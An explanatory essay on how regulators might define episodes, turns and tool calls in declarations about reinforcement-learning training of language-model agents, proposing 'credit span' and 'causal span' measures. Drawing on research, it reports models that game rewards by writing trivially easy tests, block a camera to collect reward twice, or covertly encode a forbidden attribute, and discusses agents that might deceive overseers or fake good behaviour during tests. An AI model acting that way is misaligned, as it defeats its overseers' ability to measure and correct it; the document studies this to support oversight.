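# Defining an episode, a turn and a tool call for declarations of AI training

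## What a training declaration would count

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a grader returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to train large language models (programs that produce text a small piece at a time) and, increasingly, agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and run searches or code along the way.

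A training declaration would be a developer's formal statement to an outside body, such as a regulator, about how it trained a model. Some researchers want to limit how long AI agents act on their own, and a declaration could help by stating how long the agent did so during training. Three units are commonly used to measure this. An episode is roughly one attempt at a task from start to finish, a turn is one round of interaction, and a tool call is one use of something outside the model, such as a search engine. None of these has a settled definition, so a developer can truthfully describe the same training run as very short or very long, depending on the definition it picks.

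### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Researchers call the model under training the policy because it works as a rule that turns what it has read so far into its next output. A rollout is a record of one attempt at a task, including everything the policy wrote and received. For a mathematics problem, the rollout can be a single question and answer. A checker compares the answer with the correct one, and the reward is 1 or 0. An agent's rollout is longer. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), on training small models to find and combine information, describes it as a repeating cycle of reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response, with a written answer at the end. The reward in that paper is a single number for the whole rollout, with nine tenths for the answer and one tenth for keeping to the required format.

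A reward of 0.6 means little until one knows what the policy usually scores on that task. Many developers therefore use group sampling: the policy attempts the same task several times, and the training procedure compares the attempts with one another. The result of the comparison is the advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages an output. In the formula that *Fathom-DeepResearch* uses,

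advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the rollout's reward, μ is the average reward in its group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Suppose that the policy makes eight attempts, of which two succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the outputs in the two successes more likely and the outputs in the six failures less likely, in proportion to those numbers. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

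In this basic form of the method, the same advantage applies to every output in the rollout, so a good final answer reinforces every search that led up to it, including useless ones. Some newer methods, such as *GAGPO* (2026), divide the credit more finely between steps because rewards in agent training are few and come late. In both cases, one reward at the end can affect a long stretch of behaviour, and an outside body would be trying to learn the length of that stretch from a declaration.

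The way developers build agents makes their training hard to measure. A model call is one request to the model and the response it returns, and an agent's rollout is a sequence of many such calls. A response can contain one or more requests to use a tool, such as running a search or code. The software around the model carries out these requests and adds the results to the input for the next model call.

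The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is its context window. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents that handle images as well as text, caps the window at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Long tasks overflow the window, so the software often clears it partway through the task, usually after the model has written a summary to continue from. This is called a context reset, and the part of a rollout between two resets is a segment. An agent can also hand part of the task to a sub-agent, a separate model process that typically has its own context window and reports back.

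Research papers already publish figures of this kind, mostly as caps. *Learning What to Change* (2026), on training an agent for education, allows each rollout up to 40 model calls and 32 tool calls, with a scripted learner who can take part in up to four interaction turns. These limits all describe the same rollouts, but "at most four turns" suggests something much shorter than "at most 40 model calls". Rollouts may also stop well short of a cap. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a rollout could run to 10 turns or 8,192 tokens. Rollouts rarely reached the turn limit, but early on they often reached the token limit. A declaration that simply copied the turn limit would overstate the length of most rollouts.

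### Who would want the numbers

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, singles out "long-term planning agents". When Cohen appeared on the Center for AI Policy Podcast later that year, the host defined these as algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen called agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons the central example in current research.

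Cohen and colleagues worry that an advanced agent trained to maximise its reward would have a reason to deceive people, or to put itself beyond their control, if they might at some point withhold that reward. They doubt that tests would reveal this because, as Cohen explained in the interview, an agent capable enough to recognise a test has good reason to behave well until it is over. Their core proposal is therefore to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type and to have governments control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

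A regulator working under such a rule has to recognise a dangerous agent from the way its developer made it. Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and then estimating the resources and training regime that would produce them. He offered the amount of computation as one crude proxy, and conceded that any boundary drawn today would also catch harmless systems. Episode length is an obvious part of a training regime, and Cohen's earlier "Boxed Myopic AI" design shows why it might matter. In that design, an agent works with a person in a sealed room. Its lifetime is divided into episodes, and it selects actions only for the reward of the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent then has no incentive to influence anything outside the room, because nothing there can change the reward it is working for. This protection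 depends entirely on the episode ending where its designer says it does. If a developer could declare short episodes while rewards went on reinforcing behaviour across a much longer stretch, the declaration would falsely reassure the regulator.

Other proposals would give outside bodies a use for such figures, though none depends on episodes or turns. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling an agent's agency directly, as a property separate from its intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) is a draft treaty under which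 a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), by Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo, is the proposal closest to a count. Existing rules often treat training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Osogami objects that much of an agent's ability now comes from reasoning done while it is in use. He also rejects a limit on that later computation, partly because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, which makes it unclear what a single run consists of.

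Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent takes in a row without a human. He reasons that designers can exclude any action that is dangerous in itself, and that a few harmless actions together remain low in risk, but that nobody can be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions. Under his simplest rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. This assumes that one more action never adds much danger. He grants that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and claims only that longer sequences generally let an agent reach more outcomes, including dangerous ones.

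Under his scheme, a developer would describe the actions the agent may take on its own, state the longest sequence of actions allowed before a human must step in, and explain how it defines and measures that length. It would also submit evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The developer could simply count every action, but Osogami thinks it may be more meaningful to count only actions with a tangible effect on the world, such as requests to other software or dealings with people, and to leave out single tokens and internal reasoning. He lists as open questions which actions to count and how to treat several agents working together, for which he sketches a graph of actions in place of a sequence.

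Osogami expects developers to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work. That freedom would also let a developer facing a cap of 100 actions choose a definition under which its agent takes 90. His complaint about computation applies here too, because an agent that stops at its limit, saves its notes and starts again could be counted as either beginning a new sequence or continuing the old one. He relies on legal penalties against deliberate evasion, but these require a definition clear enough to violate. His limit concerns agents at work, not in training, but a regulator who capped autonomous action would have good reason to ask what sequence lengths the developer had trained for, and would face the same problem of what to count.

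*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a document that developers keep up to date about what a system is optimising for. The template has a place for the "planning horizon" in two of its six sections, the statement of the system's goal and the description of its environment, but neither entry specifies a unit. In the paper's technical background, the agent maximises the sum of γ^t × r_t over the steps t = 0 to H, where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can give later rewards less weight, and H is the horizon, measured in steps. Yet in a box on language models, Gilbert and colleagues equate the "time horizon" with the context window, which is an amount of text. The two can differ greatly for an agent whose context the software resets, because the reward may depend on steps that left the window long ago.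 A developer could cite the paper to justify reporting either figure.

Later papers have added to the confusion over "horizon". In *Long-MDR*, the horizon is a cap on turns of tool interaction, which rises from 25 to 50 and then 75 during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, the "training horizon" is the length of the whole training run, about 312 update steps, not how long the agent acts in one attempt. If an official form had a box marked "horizon" with no further instruction, the numbers entered could not be compared.

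### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's documentation rules come closest to providing a place for such counts. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to measures for meeting their transparency duties under the AI Act, and the code includes a *Model Documentation Form* for this purpose. Item 5.1 of the form, as transcribed by Dastra, a data-protection software company, is for a general description of the main steps or stages of training. A developer could complete it without giving the number of episodes, turns or tool calls. To obtain the information, the EU's AI Office has to request it and state a legal basis and a purpose.

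California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, is also a disclosure law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, the act mainly requires certain large developers to publish how they govern AI and reduce its risks, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. None of these duties requires a developer to count anything in training. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act as a foundational but limited regime that aligns only partially or vaguely with the principles used to assess it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 would need the same check before anyone could claim that no American state requires these counts. On the European and Californian evidence,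 a developer that declared them today would be doing so voluntarily and by its own definitions.

### A running example

A hypothetical training task helps show how the definitions differ. A developer is training an agent to write a briefing on the supply of 200 medicines in five countries. The agent receives one request at the start, and no person intervenes before it delivers the briefing.

In one rollout, the lead agent makes 40 model calls and issues 60 tool requests, so some of its responses contain more than one request. Most of the requests are ordinary searches and page downloads. Five of them start helper agents, one for each country, which run in parallel in a single stage of the task. The lead continues when all five have reported back. Each helper makes 20 model calls, with one tool request in each. Another of the lead's requests runs a script it wrote, which looks up every medicine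 in a database. This takes 200 searches, and the model produces nothing while the script runs.

The lead's work does not fit into one context window, so the software resets the lead's context after its tenth, twentieth and thirtieth model calls. Each time, the lead continues from a summary it has just written. When the briefing is complete, a grader compares it with a reference version and returns one reward. The policy attempts the same briefing several times, and this rollout's advantage is calculated by comparing those attempts. The developer can apply that advantage to the lead's outputs alone or to the helpers' outputs as well.

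## Where an episode ends

A common definition of an episode in reinforcement learning is the set of states between an initial state and a terminal state. The rules of chess specify both. The pieces start in a fixed position, and the game ends with checkmate, a draw or a resignation. Most tasks given to language models have no such rules. A research agent could always run one more search, and a conversation stops when the user leaves. The developer therefore chooses the two states, usually by specifying in the training software when an attempt starts and stops. The definition doesn't limit this choice, so for the medicines briefing, the developer could place the terminal state at the delivery of the finished text, at a context reset or at the end of a single model call.

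### The label and the incentive

Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* is part of a longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. It relies on a distinction, which he draws just before it, between two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming stretch of activity, with a reward at the end, that the developer has decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or one user's conversation with a chatbot. An incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. Later events cannot change the updates, so training does not directly pressure the model to optimise for them.

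His example of punishment is a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter to the world, calling for someone to solve it within the next century. The letter may make an eventual solution more likely, but the model hasn't solved the problem by the time it is graded, so training will discourage writing such letters.

The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode often coincide, because developers tend to give the reward and reset the environment at the same moment, but this isn't guaranteed. The only limit on the incentivized episode that holds for every training procedure is the length of the whole run. If training starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode lasts six months at most. To show that it is shorter, someone has to examine the training procedure.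 Without that examination, a declared episode is an intuitive episode, but the sealed-room design that Cohen proposed requires the incentivized episode to end when the door opens.

Carlsmith measures the incentivized episode in calendar time but points out that a model may have no reason to track time that way. A pause in training or a user who takes a day to reply can lengthen the calendar period without the model doing anything more. For a declaration about how long an agent acts on its own, a count of outputs is more informative than a count of hours.

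Carlsmith writes that "by definition" the updates do not directly pressure the model towards goals that reach beyond the episode. A reader commenting on this part of the report objected that the whole of training is the only period for which anyone knows this by definition. The reader also argued that a reward given inside an episode can favour concern for what comes after it. For example, developers with excellent tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could reward the patterns that show it caring about events after some time t. Every reward would arrive before t, but the developers would be training directly for an interest in what happens afterwards. The reader proposed "incentivizing episode" as a better name, since we can know which period supplies the incentives without knowing what the model will come to want.

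The second argument is correct, and the new name is an improvement. Carlsmith accepts much of the argument. He thinks a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in one episode might learn to want gold coins over all time. His "by definition" claim holds only if it means that later events do not themselves alter the updates. That narrower claim is still useful to a regulator, because training records can show which rewards went into which updates but not what a model wants.

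The reader's first argument goes too far. Six months is the right answer for someone who knows only the procedure's dates. Someone who has also confirmed that the attempts run in separate environments, and that each update uses only rewards from its own attempt, can defend a much shorter period. The shorter period is justified only if they have understood the procedure correctly, and even a very simple procedure can be misleading.

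### Cooperation between one-step episodes

The period a developer calls an episode can differ from the period over which training incentivizes the agent to maximize reward. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day either takes +1 for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent, and a developer who calls each day an episode. If training responds only to the current day's reward, the agent should learn to take the +1. If it learns to give, then training has rewarded it for sacrificing the current day's reward to benefit a later day, so the day was not the incentivized episode.

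*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment of this type with smaller stakes. At each step, the agent chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing what it did before. Cooperating reduces its reward by 1/2 at that step and increases its reward by 1 at the next.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
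| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2, so cooperation is better in the long run. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 so that the algorithm would count only the current step's reward. Each step should then be its own episode, and an agent trained as intended should defect.

The agents defected when trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. They did so because defecting now earns 1/2 more on average than cooperating now, whatever the agent did before. If the agent cooperated at the previous step with probability q, defecting earns q − 1/2 on average and cooperating earns q − 1.

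Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, gave a less clear result. It always learned to defect until Krueger and colleagues gave it an unusual start. They added one artificial memory of having defected after a defection and earned −1/2, and set the initial state so that the previous action counted as cooperation. From that start, 10 of 30 agents came to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted when the experimenters extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

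The cause was a correlation between the agent's successive actions. A Q-learning agent mostly repeats itself, so its cooperative actions mostly follow cooperation and earn 0, while its defections in a defecting phase mostly follow defection and earn −1/2. The running estimates therefore credit cooperation at one step with a benefit produced by cooperation at the previous step. Because the effect needed a contrived start, it is little evidence of how often ordinary training goes this way, but it does show that a discount of 0 does not always confine the incentive to one step.

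Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, Krueger and colleagues saw high levels of cooperation under this method, even though each learner still used REINFORCE with a discount of 0 and had no special start. They propose two mechanisms. First, selection after several steps can favour a learner for benefits that the step-by-step updates ignore. Second, a learner that is cooperating at the moment of selection was probably cooperating one step earlier too, and that earlier cooperation raises its score. The second mechanism can work even when selection happens after every step. To isolate the first, they replaced the copying with an outer round of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared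 only when the interval was longer than one step.

They also found a partial remedy, which they call context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a different learner collects the benefit of each cooperative act. Cooperation fell close to the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings, though with ten learners and selection at every step it could still reach 20%. The remedy did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation.

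The agents in this test had a single adjustable number, so the rates are not a sound basis for estimates about language models. The structure does carry over, because developers of language models also choose between training runs and keep the versions that score best. Carlsmith expects this selection to exert much weaker pressure than the updates themselves, depending on the details. That seems reasonable when a developer compares a handful of runs, but less so when the comparison is automatic and frequent.

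### Deriving the credit span

A regulator needs a unit that somebody can work out from the training procedure, whatever the developer has chosen to call an episode. The credit span is this reference's own construction for the purpose, and it starts from the formula for an update. In the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use on language models, training changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

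Σ A_t × ∇ log π(o_t | c_t)

where the sum runs over the outputs t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here o_t is an output, c_t is everything the policy had read when it produced that output, and π(o_t | c_t) is the probability that the policy gave it. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ so that the output becomes more likely. A_t is the advantage, and a reward can influence the update only through this number.

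The credit span of a reward r is the set of outputs that meet two conditions:

1. The output could affect r.
2. r enters the advantage that weights the output's update.

Neither condition is enough alone. In the cooperation test, yesterday's action affects today's reward, which satisfies the first condition. But with a discount of 0, today's reward never enters the update for yesterday's action, which is why the REINFORCE agents learned to defect. An outsider using only the first condition would report a span of two actions when the training used a span of one.

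With group sampling, the second condition alone would make an episode too long. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts succeeded, and each success had an advantage of about +1.73. If a third attempt had also succeeded, the average reward would have risen to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.48, so the advantage of each success would have dropped to about +1.29. The third attempt's reward therefore affects the updates for the first attempt, even though nothing the policy wrote in the first attempt could have changed that reward. Counting the other attempts would make the span eight times as long merely because the developer sampled eight times.

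This exclusion applies only if the attempts cannot affect one another. Suppose all eight write to the same live database, and one of the two successful attempts corrupts the other's data, making it fail. The attempt that corrupted the data is now the only success, and its advantage rises from about +1.73 to about +2.65. An output in one attempt could affect the reward of another, so both conditions hold and the attempts belong to one span. A developer who wants to leave the group out of its count should have to state that the environments were separate.

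The word "could" in the first condition is deliberately broad. A search that returned nothing useful still belongs to the span if its result went back into the policy's input, because a better search might have changed the answer. With a narrower condition, the developer would have to judge which outputs affected the answer, and could lower its count by deciding that few of them did.

Removing the second condition gives the causal span (also this reference's own term), which is everything that could affect the reward, whether or not the developer trained on it. In the running example, if the final reward weights only the lead agent's outputs, the credit span is 40 outputs, one for each of its model calls. If the reward weights the helpers' outputs too, the credit span is 140 outputs. In both cases, the causal span includes all 140 model calls, the results that the tools returned and the 200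 database searches. The context resets don't change these counts, because the reward depends on, and weights, what the lead wrote before each reset.

An experiment from Google DeepMind shows that the credit span can matter even when every other number stays the same. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on two-step programming tasks. The model first wrote test cases, which another model scored for being valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also weighted the update for the tests. The model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass, and its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. When each reward weighted only the update for its own step, the model earned less reward during training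 but wrote better programs.

Both versions had two-step episodes and the same rewards. The credit span for the second step's reward was two outputs in one version and one in the other, and the model learned to prepare an easy test for itself only with the longer span. A declaration that gave only the episode length would have described both versions identically. The same paper also tested an agent in a small simulated world where it could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. The agent became more likely to do this as the researchers lengthened the horizon over which training optimised.

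A window of several steps is harder to interpret than a window of one. Farquhar and colleagues note that if each action is credited with the next several rewards, rewards beyond that window still shape how the agent will behave inside it, and so indirectly affect what the action earns. They expect this to be milder than optimising over the full length, but hard to predict. The credit span given for each reward would then be correct, but the agent might still act with rewards further ahead in view than the number suggests.

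The credit span does not account for selection between learners. In the population experiments, every update had a span of one action, and the cooperative behaviour came from copying the best-scoring learners, a step the update formula does not describe.

### Value estimates at a time limit

Many training methods also maintain a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a given point. This matters for where an episode ends, because software that stops early can use the estimate in place of the rewards that would have followed.

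Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for stopping an agent after a fixed time. Sometimes the limit belongs to the task, as in a race to get as far as possible in 300 steps. Sometimes the task has no natural end, and the developer stops and restarts the agent only to give it more varied experience. In the second case, they argue, treating the time limit as a real ending is a mistake, because it teaches the agent that no further reward was available. The training target y for the value of a state should instead be

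y = r, when the task itself has ended

y = r + γ × v(s′), at every other step, including a stop at a time limit

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the value estimate for the next state. Researchers call this use of a prediction inside a training target "bootstrapping".

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, a reward of 1 would arrive at step 100, and the software stops every attempt at step 10. The reward is 90 steps past the cut-off, so an accurate value estimate there is 0.99^90, or about 0.40. The training procedure adds that amount as though the agent were going to collect the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate would be below 0.0001, and the ten-step limit would almost entirely exclude the reward from training, as it appears to.

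An estimate can account for a reward at step 100 even if no attempt passes step 10, because attempts can start in different places. Some start close to the reward and collect it, which raises the estimate for the states where they started. When other attempts end in those states, the higher estimate raises the estimates for the states that came earlier in those attempts. Over many attempts, information about the reward passes back through a chain of short episodes. Pardo and colleagues therefore advise developers who use short time limits to vary the starting states.

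Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained in 200-step episodes with an estimate at each cut-off of the reward that would have followed. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. When a 300-step limit was part of the task and the agent was told how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance, and then fell. Declarations for both training runs would show episodes of a few hundred steps, although only the first produced a robot that could keep hopping. In a third task, an agent that pushed a cube towards a series of targets trained in 50-step episodes and did well in trials of 1,000 steps.

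The credit span leaves out the rewards that trained the value estimate. Those rewards came from other attempts, which the current output could not have affected, so they fail the first condition. For an attempt that stops at step 10, the span is at most ten outputs. Extending the definition to include every past reward that shaped the estimate would make the span as long as the training run and useless for comparing procedures. It is simpler to declare the value estimate separately.

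The group comparison described earlier needs no value estimate, but PPO trains one. Pardo and colleagues used PPO for Hopper, and developers also apply it to language models. With PPO, a developer could stop the lead agent in the running example after ten model calls and use the value estimate in place of the final grade. Papers may not report this choice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how design choices affect the training of simulated walking robots, found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits and described the choice as "often overlooked or left undocumented".

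### Rewards that look ahead

A grader can also score an action on its predicted consequences. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who is very good at predicting consequences. The model acts, the supervisor predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually produce, and the update follows immediately. If the predictions were perfect, the update would be identical to one made after waiting for the coins. Carlsmith still limits the incentivized episode to consequences that have happened before the update. This makes the concept easier to apply, but a developer could then train an agent to plan over years in episodes of a few minutes.

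Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) built a milder version in *CollabLLM*. They wanted a chatbot to ask useful questions instead of guessing what a vague request meant, and thought that rewarding each response for its immediate quality discouraged this. Their method rewards a response only after simulating up to w further turns of the conversation, with the language model GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward combines success at the user's task, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. If w = 0, the reward depends only on the response itself.

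Wu and colleagues trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on a document-editing task and compared windows of one, two and three further turns. All three did better than immediate rewards, and wider windows generally helped. They judged a window of two turns the best balance between benefit and computation. On ambiguous questions from a separate benchmark not used in training, the trained model asked for clarification about 53% of the time, against 16% for the original. It also asked more often when the question was clear, and its accuracy on clear questions fell from about 90% to 72%.

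A developer could truthfully describe this training as a series of one-response episodes. The credit span is also one response, because each response has its own reward and the replies in the simulated continuation receive no update from that reward. The causal span is longer, because everything in the simulated turns could affect the reward. At w = 2, it includes two more user messages and two more replies. This difference is a strong reason to ask for both spans.

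The causal span is less helpful when nobody simulates anything. In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), an overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The agent still learns to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof does not rule out the agent learning to mislead the overseer about the current step.

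The protection disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes, as the MONA experiment on loan decisions shows. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrite, while a model trained with MONA did not. The researchers then gave the rewritten text to a copy of the decision-making model that received no further training, and used the quality of that copy's decision as the approval. With this change, the model trained with MONA also learned to hint at nationality. Training still worked on one step at a time, so the credit span was one output in both MONA versions, although only the second produced hints.

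Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval in a rough order, from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and scores the result.
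5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The overseer plays out the whole task in reality and calculates what ordinary reinforcement learning would have calculated.

Their successful experiments used the second source, and CollabLLM uses something close to the fifth. With the sixth, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name. Whether the credit span shows this depends on how the developer plays out continuations. If the developer plays out one continuation and uses its final reward for every step, that reward weights all the steps and the span has its full length. If the developer plays out a new continuation after each step, each final reward weights a single output and the credit span is one.

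### What to declare beside the span

The running example shows how much the number can vary. In each row of the table, the developer trains only the lead agent, which finishes the briefing in 40 model calls.

| How the lead's outputs earn their reward | Credit span | Influence that the credit span leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The grade of the finished briefing weights them all | 40 outputs | None from later in the task |
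| The software stops after 10 model calls and a value estimate replaces the grade | 10 outputs | A predicted grade for the finished briefing |
| An overseer scores each output by how useful it looks | 1 output | The overseer's forecast of the rest of the task |
| The software finishes the briefing anew after each output and grades the result | 1 output | A real grade, after up to 39 more model calls by the lead |

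In the second row, the count uses the estimate as the reward. All four developers could be training an agent to produce the same briefing. The last declares a span of one, even though it rewards each output for real results at the end of the task.

The declaration therefore has to give the causal span next to the credit span, which would expose the fourth developer. For the second, the declaration has to state whether the software adds a value estimate when it cuts an attempt short, and with what discount factor. A developer who uses no such estimate can say so in one line, and a false statement would be a clear violation.

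The declaration should also specify whether each reward is based on an observed outcome, a simulated outcome or a forecast. For a simulation or forecast, it should include the number of further steps covered and who or what acts in them. The six sources of approval can serve as categories. Selection needs a separate entry listing how many learners or runs the developer compared, how often it compared them, and what stretch of behaviour it scored them on.

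The size of an output also matters. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training one step at a time offers little protection if a single step can do serious harm, and they advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate. One of the lead's 40 outputs started a script that ran 200 searches, and a credit span of one could consist of that output alone.

Human forecasts will remain the weakest entry. A simulation has a fixed number of turns and a value estimate has a discount factor, but an overseer who marks a step as promising may be thinking about the next paragraph or the next year. The developer can hand over its instructions to the overseer, and an outside body can check whether they mention a time horizon, but training records don't show how far ahead the overseer actually looked.

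## What counts as one turn

The credit span counts outputs, and each output so far has been one model response. Most papers and software toolkits count turns instead, but they use the word for units of very different sizes. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, complain that some researchers apply "multi-turn" to a single question that a model answers using tools. They say such differences make results impossible to compare across papers.

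The smallest unit in use is the token. A larger one is a command and its result. For example, in TextWorld, a text adventure game that Wang and Ammanabrolu use for training, the agent writes "go south" and the game replies with a description of a garden. A model call can contain several commands. A chunk runs from one interaction with the outside world to the next. The largest unit is a full exchange with a user, which covers everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

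The table applies these units to the medicines briefing. It assumes that every response is 500 tokens long.

| Unit | Lead agent alone | Lead and helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Token written by the model | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Command and its result | 60 | 160 |
| Model call | 40 | 140 |
| Chunk | 40 at most | 140 at most |
| Exchange with the user | 1 | 1 |

### One rollout as tokens and as turns

To apply reinforcement learning, a researcher first describes the task as a decision process, specifying the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take and how each action leads to the next state. The horizon is the number of actions the agent takes under this description, so it depends on what the researcher counts as an action.

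*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same interaction in two ways. In the token-level version, the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. In the turn-level version, the state is the whole history up to the latest user message or tool result, and the action is the model's entire response. The lead agent's rollout has 20,000 actions in the token-level version and 40 in the turn-level version.

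The probability of the rollout is the same in both. A language model produces a response one token at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(a | h) = π(a₁ | h) × π(a₂ | h, a₁) × π(a₃ | h, a₁, a₂) × …

A rollout has the same probability whether each response or each token counts as an action. Suppose a rollout has two responses of three tokens each, and the tool called between them always returns the same result. If the token probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in the first response and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in the second, the responses have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.25. Counting each response as an action gives two actions and a rollout probability of 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09. Counting each token as an action gives six actions, and multiplying their probabilities also gives 0.09.

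*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that both descriptions give every rollout the same probability and total reward, provided that splitting the responses into tokens loses no information, the rules for rewarding and stopping are the same, and later rewards aren't discounted. The environment doesn't affect this equality because it reacts only to complete responses.

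The same holds for the basic training update. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the change that makes a response more likely is the sum of the changes that make each of its tokens more likely. Since group sampling gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a developer could count 40 responses as steps instead of 20,000 tokens without altering the update. The two counts can produce different updates once the developer limits how far each update may move the policy, because the software can apply that limit per token or per response.

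The choice has more effect when training relies on a value estimate. Li and colleagues point out that most steps in the token-level version add one token to the text, but the step after a tool request adds a block of tool output. They argue that this mixture makes the value estimate harder to learn. Their method estimates the value once per turn, using the same amount of compute. They report better results on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle.

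In one training run of a search agent, Ren and colleagues found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the value estimate within a rollout, across 2,048 rollouts of about eight turns each. This supports the turn as a natural unit for this kind of agent. However, the result comes from a single run, and the remaining variation within turns was useful enough that their method assigns some credit token by token.

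### Discounts and stored steps

The discount factor is where an undeclared unit would mislead most. *Let It Flow*, the technical report on an agent model named ROME, explains the problem with discounting by the token: over thousands of tokens, the reward that reaches the early ones shrinks to almost nothing. *Let It Flow* (2025) therefore divides each rollout into chunks. A chunk usually contains some reasoning and a tool request, and it ends when the request takes effect outside the model or the task is complete. Every token in a chunk gets the same weight,

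G = γ^d × R

where R is the final reward, γ is the discount factor and d is the number of chunks between this one and the end.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and each of the lead's 40 responses is one chunk. The first response gets 0.99^39, or about 68%, of the final reward. If the same discount applied to each of the 20,000 tokens instead, the first token would get 0.99^19,999 of the reward, a fraction with more than 80 zeros after the decimal point. The developer would need a γ of about 0.99998 to give the first response about 68% under token-level discounting. A declaration that listed "discount factor 0.99" without the unit could therefore describe training in which the lead's first search gets most of the final reward or almost none of it.

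A chunk is often, but not always, a single model call. If the lead wrote each of its three summaries in a separate call with no tool request, each summary would belong to the chunk that followed it, and 40 model calls would make 37 chunks. The difference would be larger for an agent that often plans or takes notes in calls that don't request a tool.

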